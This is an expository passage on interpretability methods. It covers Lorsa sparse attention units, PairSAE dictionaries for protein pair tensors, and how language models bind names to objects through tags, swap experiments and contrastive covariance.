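Before they trained multi-token transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads. Some of these heads carried out single skip-trigrams, but training proved difficult and the results stayed messy. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a similar design work. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of units, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

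$$z^m_i=\sum_{j\le i}A^{h(m)}_{ij}\,(w_m\cdot x_j)$$

$w_m$ is the direction that unit $m$ reads at earlier positions, and $A^{h(m)}$ is a learned attention pattern that the unit shares with a group of others. At each position, only the units with the largest values write to the output. The terms of the sum show how much each earlier token contributed.

In each layer of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 attention heads with about 6,000 Lorsa units, 64 of which were active at a time. The units shared 96 sets of query and key weights. Each set kept all 64 dimensions of an original head because performance fell with fewer. So although a Lorsa unit copies something simple, the condition for copying it can be as complex as in an original head.

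One unit performs induction only for "you". It matches a feature for the current token, such as "thank", with a position where "you" follows the same token. Another responds when the previous token is "can" or "could", so it is a feature of one earlier token. In Llama-3.1-8B, six units respond to the numbers in "36+62=". For the first number, one responds to 27–43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, but each unit responds to just one operand, so later computation has to add the two.

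When a language model rated how easy the units were to interpret, Lorsa scored higher than SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. About a quarter of Lorsa's units spread over several original heads, which He and colleagues take as evidence of attention superposition. This falls short of the example Luger and colleagues want. The "you" unit, for instance, divides almost equally between two heads, but each is recognisable as an induction head by itself.

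In the version published in 2026, He and colleagues add induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens, and a toy transformer that they replaced entirely with sparse parts. In the earlier version, most units were inactive, and early attempts to find units in one layer that set up the queries or keys of units in a later layer failed.

The shared patterns can also be very coarse. OpenMOSS's software guide, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, gives a sample configuration for Qwen3-1.7B with 65,536 units but only 16 sets of queries and keys, so 4,096 units share each attention pattern. The guide also recommends initializing training with the original model's attention weights. A close match between a Lorsa pattern and an original head may therefore be partly due to this initialization.

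The four approaches learn different parts of a token pair:

| Method | Where attention goes | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | Mixes the model's own patterns | One learned direction per feature |
| QK diagonalization | Learns matching query and key features | Not covered |
| Singular vectors | Reads pairs of directions from the weights | Not covered |
| Lorsa | Learns patterns that groups of units share | One learned direction per unit |

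Luger and colleagues point out that multi-token transcoders and Lorsa both split a general copying operation into many units, because each unit copies only one direction. So a separate unit for "you" doesn't show that the model treats "you" differently from other words it copies.

Researchers can already combine Lorsa with QK attribution on a public model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists a set of Lorsa dictionaries released in April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes diagrams of the model's computations that include Lorsa units alongside MLP transcoder features. For each Lorsa unit, the diagrams list the pairs of query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention.

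### A model that stores a vector for every pair

Language models calculate a score for each pair of positions but don't carry a representation of the pair from layer to layer. Some models of protein structure do, including Boltz-2, which predicts the shape of proteins and how strongly they bind to small molecules. Boltz-2 keeps a vector of 384 numbers for each token, such as an amino acid in a protein, and a vector of 128 numbers for each ordered pair of tokens. The pair vectors form a three-dimensional array called the pair tensor, and they influence how attention moves information between tokens.

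The number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. A complex of 512 tokens has 262,144 pair vectors containing about 34 million numbers, while its token vectors contain fewer than 200,000. Encoding each pair separately would produce 262,144 lists of active features, and a concept that involves a whole region of the protein would be spread over thousands of them.

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, avoid this by summarising the tensor for each token before training an SAE. The method has four steps:

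1. Flatten the tensor so that each token has one long row containing all the pairs in which it comes first. Do the same for the pairs in which it comes second.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to both tables and keep 64 coordinates per token from each. This is the N-mode SVD, which decomposes an array along each of its dimensions in turn.
3. Join these 128 numbers to the token's own 384 and encode them with an SAE of 16,384 features.
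4. Use the same features to reconstruct both the token vectors and the pair vectors.

If $h_i$ is the list of feature activations for token $i$, the reconstructions are

$$\hat s_i=D^s h_i+b^s,\qquad \hat z_{ij}=D^{\text{row}}h_i+D^{\text{col}}h_j+b^z$$

The summary is a flawed input for a shared dictionary because the same coordinate can represent different, or even opposite, things in different complexes. This happens because PairSAE decomposes each complex separately and the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary.

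Migliorini and colleagues trained the SAE on 40,000 complexes and compared its features with the labels in UniProt, a database of proteins. For each label, they chose the feature and threshold that predicted it best, then measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on new complexes. They ran the same test on the last-layer neurons of ESM-2, a language model for proteins. The table gives the share of labels with an F1 of at least 0.5:

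| Features | Recall measured by token | Recall measured by complex |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE, layer 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| ESM-2 neurons | 0.8% | 19.7% |

Some features matched their labels closely. One for the active sites of certain proteases (enzymes that cut proteins) reached a per-token F1 of 0.93, and one for disulfide bonds, which link two cysteines in a protein, reached 0.79.

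The gap between 29.1% and 0.8% doesn't show that the pair tensor helped, because the comparison also changes the model, replaces neurons with a sparse dictionary, and offers many more candidates for each label. Comparing against an SAE trained only on Boltz-2's token vectors would isolate the contribution of the pairs. Because the labels apply to individual amino acids, even a perfect score would show only that the features describe tokens well.

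### Why an additive decoder can't match two tokens

PairSAE reconstructs a pair vector by adding a term for the row token to a term for the column token. The interaction contrast is calculated from the four combinations of row features ($h_i$ or $h_i'$) and column features ($h_j$ or $h_j'$). Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the contrast is always zero. The decoder can represent "this token is a cysteine" and "that token is a cysteine", but it has no term for "these two cysteines are bonded to each other".

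Suppose that cysteine A bonds with C and cysteine B bonds with D, and that one direction in the pair vectors is 1 for bonded pairs and 0 for others:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The contrast in this table is 2. The best sum of a row term and a column term is 0.5 in every cell, so it doesn't show who bonds with whom.

PairSAE can get around this only through what each token's features encode. The encoder receives a summary of all of a token's pairs, so one feature could mark A and C as members of one bond, and another could mark B and D as members of a second. But the decoder would still add the two tokens' contributions. If each bond's feature adds 0.5 for a row token and 0.5 for a column token, all four pairs in the table get a value of 1. A reader could tell which tokens are bonded by comparing their features, but not from the reconstructed pair vectors.

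Multiplying the features of the two tokens would remove the limit:

$$\hat z_{ij}=D^{\text{row}}h_i+D^{\text{col}}h_j+b^z+\sum_m(p_m\cdot h_i)(r_m\cdot h_j)\,e_m$$

Each added term has the same form as a feature in QK diagonalization, except that it adds a direction $e_m$ to the pair vector instead of a number to an attention score. A researcher could test whether such terms help by checking how well the dictionary identifies which cysteines bond with each other, since the UniProt test only covers whether each cysteine has a bond.

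## Features that mark which tokens belong together

Working out which of two people has which of two objects in ordinary text is like working out which cysteines bond with each other. Researchers call the link between a name and its object a binding. A model can't learn in training that Ann has the cup in a particular story, so it has to form the binding as it reads, using a mechanism that works for any names and objects.

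### Why token-level features can't settle who has the cup

The texts "Ann has the cup. Bob has the key." and "Ann has the key. Bob has the cup." contain the same tokens in a different order. If each is followed by "Who has the cup?", the answers differ. Every token-level feature, such as one for "cup", has the same activation on its token in both texts.

Suppose a head at the end of the question sums the token-level features of all earlier positions, with attention weights that depend only on which tokens it compares. It writes the same vector for both texts, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck, which have the same representation if the model just adds a duck vector to a capybara vector.

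*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) expresses the missing information as conditional binding information, $I(O;Z\mid F)$, which is how much a representation $Z$ reveals about the combinations $O$ beyond what the separate features $F$ reveal. Here $F$ lists the names and objects, and $O$ is who has what. If both pairings are equally likely, a representation can carry up to 1 bit of this information, and a vector that lists only the token-level features carries none. With three people and three objects, there are six pairings, so the maximum is about 2.6 bits if they are equally likely.

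Stored pair features could record which name goes with which object, but 1,000 names and 1,000 objects would require a million of them. The model can instead add one tag to "Ann" and "cup" and another to "Bob" and "key". To find the name that goes with "cup", it looks for the name with the same tag. This requires only as many tags as there are pairs in the text.

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such tags can look meaningless because they refer to something in the text instead of describing it. The top activations of a feature for one tag would fall on unrelated names and objects.

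### Binding vectors and the swap experiment

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of tags in the larger LLaMA and Pythia models. Their main task paired people with countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and then asked which city one of the people lives in. They proposed that the residual stream at each name and country is a sum of two parts:

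$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country, and $k$ is the pair's number, starting at 0. The vectors $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the words, and the binding vectors $b_E$ and $b_A$ are the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags, $b(1)-b(0)$, by averaging over 500 samples with different words.

They then added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should exchange the countries' tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the people. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, judged by the pairing in the text:

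| Tags exchanged | Question about person 1 | Question about person 2 | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edit had only damaged the model, accuracy would have been near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, so the answer depends on whether the two tags match, not on either tag alone. For person 1, the interaction contrast is $0.99-0.00-0.00+0.97=1.96$, close to the maximum of 2.

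Tags also carried over between tasks. On a version with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.31 for random vectors. Sums and multiples of tags often worked as tags too, although the model confused pairs whose tags were close together. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different binding mechanism.

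In another experiment, they changed the position encodings so that the two people traded places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that once the model has written the tag, the tag determines the pairing. The experiment doesn't show how the model chooses the tag. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises later work which found that the tags record order of mention. Editing an entity's vector along the few directions that encode this order changed what the model linked the entity with.

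### Order, content and direct pointers

The best evidence for order of mention came from texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists with pairs of texts designed so that different ways of retrieving the answer lead to different words:

| | Original text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
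| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the source text into the run on the original text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer reveals what the copied vector contained:

- "Jam" means that it contained the group's place in the list, here the second. This is the positional mechanism.
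- "Ale" means that it contained the name in the question, "Ann". This is the lexical mechanism, which retrieves by content.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer word itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.

If the copied vector has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for groups at the start and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The other two mechanisms gave sharper signals for these middle groups.

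The model mainly used the lexical mechanism to retrieve the last word in a group and the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the first. In "Ann has the cup", the vector at "Ann" can't contain "cup", because "cup" comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who has the cup?" by searching for a name marked with "cup". It first has to obtain a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source text whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original text. Copying the vector from the source text into the original at the same layer didn't produce "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The first copy failed because the vector at that layer held a pointer, and the original text had no "cod" for it to point to.

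They also built a formula that combines the three mechanisms. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's real distribution of answers, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for the positional mechanism alone. The 0.44 understates the positional mechanism, because that version puts all its probability on a single group, and even a uniform guess scores 0.50. When the positional signal can spread over neighbouring groups, it scores about 0.76 without the other two mechanisms, so order of mention explains a good deal even in long lists.

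*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also gives order a central role. It reports that models find stated facts by order of mention, using addresses that work across different texts. The addresses of later facts are closer together, which could make those facts easier to confuse.

Training also affects which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched content. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained small models from scratch to link arbitrary tokens. When any token could fill any role in training, exchanging the tags changed the answer in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when every token always had the same role, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. With limited data like this, a model can learn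 which words go together instead of learning to bind. Networks without attention also reached 100%, but they received all positions at once, whereas a transformer's MLP layers process each position separately.

### Pairings that change later in the text

A text can also change a pairing after stating it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests models on texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and an instruction then swaps the contents. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at the original mentions can't reflect the later instruction. The model could record the updated pairings after the instruction, or keep the original tags and change where it looks when it reaches the question.

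The evidence favours redirection. In Gemma-2-9B, copying vectors at the colon where the answer begins changed the answers more strongly than copying them at the end of the swap instruction. Oh and Demberg also copied only the attention patterns of one group of heads at the colon from another text. When the other text required an object from a different place in the list, the logit of the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. When the other text had different objects in the same places, the logit of the other text's object rose by only 0.26. So these heads determine which position is read but don't supply the content.

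Oh and Demberg also shifted the tags in these heads' queries and keys. The values show how far attention moved towards the other pair, measured as a change in the log of the attention ratio:

| Model | Random direction | Query | Keys | Query and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma, the two shifts cancelled each other, as they should if the heads match a tag in the query with a tag in the key. In Llama, shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and the two shifts didn't cancel when combined. The evidence for matching tags is much weaker in Llama, at least for tags that Oh and Demberg could estimate by averaging.

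### Contrastive covariance step by step

Contrastive covariance is the method that Lee and colleagues used to find matches between queries and keys without an SAE. For a chosen property, such as order of mention, it has six steps:

1. Take a query $q$, which has some value of the property.
2. Take a key $k^+$ with the same value.
3. Take a key $k^-$ with a different value, but otherwise like $k^+$.
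4. Repeat this for many examples. Average the products of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, separately for the two kinds of key, and subtract:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

5. Apply singular value decomposition, $\Delta C=U\Sigma V^\top$. The leading columns of $U$ span the property's subspace on the query side, and those of $V$ span it on the key side.
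6. Set the rank $r$, the number of directions to keep, to the smallest number whose squared singular values make up 99% of the total:

$$\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i^2\ge 0.99\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

For example, suppose that a head has just two dimensions, one for order and one for topic, and that both take the values 1 and −1. For matching keys, the product of the two order values is always 1, and for the others it is always −1. The product of the topic values averages 0.6 in both cases, because texts tend to stay on topic. The difference is then

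$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The topic cancels, leaving only the direction for order. In a larger head with singular values of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, the squares add up to 34.2. The largest square accounts for 73% of this total and the largest two for 99.4%, so the rank is 2. Squaring makes the rule insensitive to weak directions. The rule drops a direction a tenth as strong as a single dominant one, because it contributes just under 1% of the total.

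### Testing the method on a known answer

Lee and colleagues checked the method on single heads they had trained to match two independent properties. Each head had to find one of 16 items and return its label. The method recovered the correct rank for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both.

To test the subspaces causally, they took the key of the correct item and the key of another item and exchanged their coordinates within the recovered subspace. With $P=VV^\top$ built from the leading $r$ columns of $V$, the new key of the correct item is

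$$\tilde k_{\text{correct}}=k_{\text{correct}}+P\,(k_{\text{other}}-k_{\text{correct}})$$

and the other key changes in the opposite direction. Exchanging both properties moved all the attention to the other item, in a test on 51,200 samples. Exchanging coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The random exchange became more effective as the two properties filled up the head, because it then replaced nearly the whole key. A random control is therefore most informative when the subspace is small compared with the head.

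### Categories and bindings in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In Llama, they found five directions for categories such as fruits and animals, each from a separate rank-1 comparison.

The design makes this result likely, because all the queries in one comparison ask for the same category. If those queries were identical, the difference would be

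$$\Delta C=q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k^+]-\mathbb{E}[k^-]\big)^\top$$

which can't have a rank above 1, however many directions the head uses to recognise fruit. The intervention is better evidence than the rank, since exchanging the recovered directions moved far more attention than exchanging random ones.

For bindings, they used 3,000 texts with nine objects in nine boxes and a question such as which box the jam is in. They studied the nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. They made two comparisons:

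| Property | Matching key | Non-matching key | Usual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | The box at the queried object's place in the list | Boxes at other places | 2 or 3 |
| Content | The box that holds the queried object, "jam" | The same box in a copy of the text with "pen" for "jam" | 9 or 10 |

The comparison for content is especially well controlled because the box keeps its label and its place in the list. The ranks levelled off once the texts contained enough objects, so the content subspace doesn't add a direction for each new object.

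On 1,000 test texts, swapping either the order or the content coordinates of two boxes moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random coordinates had almost no effect. This result agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models combine order and content, and it also shows where individual heads encode them. Lee and colleagues also ran the interventions for categories and bindings on Qwen3-4B.

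Researchers can also use the subspaces to divide an attention score into an order part, a content part and a remainder, much as QK attribution divides it into pairs of SAE features. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first. In an example from Llama, content contributed more than order, but Lee and colleagues note that the content subspace is also larger.

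### What the subspaces can miss

Contrastive covariance requires a property chosen in advance, and it also picks up anything else that differs consistently between the matching and non-matching keys. In the comparison for order, the third box is always later in the text than the second, so the subspace could partly encode distance in tokens. Varying the amount of filler between the groups would help separate order from distance.

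The recovered ranks are also wrong when a head has too few dimensions for everything it matches, as some of the toy heads did. This is hard to rule out in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the properties a real head matches. The order and content subspaces are small, but a head that has them may match many other things.

### The re-pairing test

To test whether a feature takes part in binding, a researcher can keep the tokens the same and change who has what. Changing only the objects isn't enough, because that also changes the order in which they appear. Four texts separate the two effects:

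- A: "Ann has the cup. Bob has the key."
- B: "Bob has the key. Ann has the cup."
- C: "Ann has the key. Bob has the cup."
- D: "Bob has the cup. Ann has the key."

Ann has the cup in A and B, and Bob has it in C and D. Unlike the test with four matched inputs, this one never removes a word, so a feature can't respond to a word's absence. These are the activations of four idealised features at "cup":

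| Feature | A | B | C | D | Mean of A and B minus mean of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word in the second sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cup" with "Ann" anywhere before it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "cup" that belongs to Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we used only A and C, a feature for the second sentence would seem to track the pairing. If we used only A and D, we couldn't distinguish a feature for Ann's cup from one that activates whenever "Ann" appears anywhere before "cup".

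The feature for Ann's cup is a stored pair feature, and it should fall silent when the researcher replaces "Ann" and "cup" with "Tom" and "hat". A tag should keep working with new words, but a tag based on order has no pairing effect at "cup" alone, as the second row of the table shows. The researcher has to measure it at the name as well:

| Tag for the second sentence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
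| Activation at "Ann" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation at "cup" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do they match? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The match between the two activations follows the pairing, though neither activation does on its own. The tag is an ordinary feature at each position, and when a head compares two tags, the result is an attention pair feature. The tags for names and objects may point in different directions, as the separate vectors $b_E$ and $b_A$ allow, so an SAE might have one feature for "second person" and another for "second object". It helps to compare every candidate feature at the name with every candidate at the object.

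Texts A and C can also be used to check the code. They are identical up to "Ann has the", so every activation at "Ann" should be the same in both. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) points out that a name's vector can't contain an object that comes later, but it can contain an address that the model later links to the object. The vector at "Ann" may therefore play a role in binding even if we don't find "cup" in it.

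Before interpreting the activations, the researcher should check that the model answers correctly in all four texts. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested eight models with eight pairs and found that recall ranged from 0.27 to 0.96, and from 0.10 to 0.31 after 256 tokens of unrelated text. When the model answers incorrectly, a feature may fail to follow the pairing only because the model has not retained it. The texts should also avoid words that usually go together, because a model could link "chef" with "knife" without binding anything.

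A feature that passes the earlier tests may record the pairing without the model using it, so the last step is to edit the feature. In text A, the researcher swaps the tag features' contributions at "cup" and "key" and asks the model who has the cup. If the model relies on these features, the answer should change from Ann to Bob. Also swapping the contributions at the two names should restore the original answer, and random vectors of the same length should have no effect. If the first swap doesn't change the answer, the model may be using content or a direct pointer instead. The researcher can then repeat the test in the middle of a longer list, where order of mention is a weaker guide.
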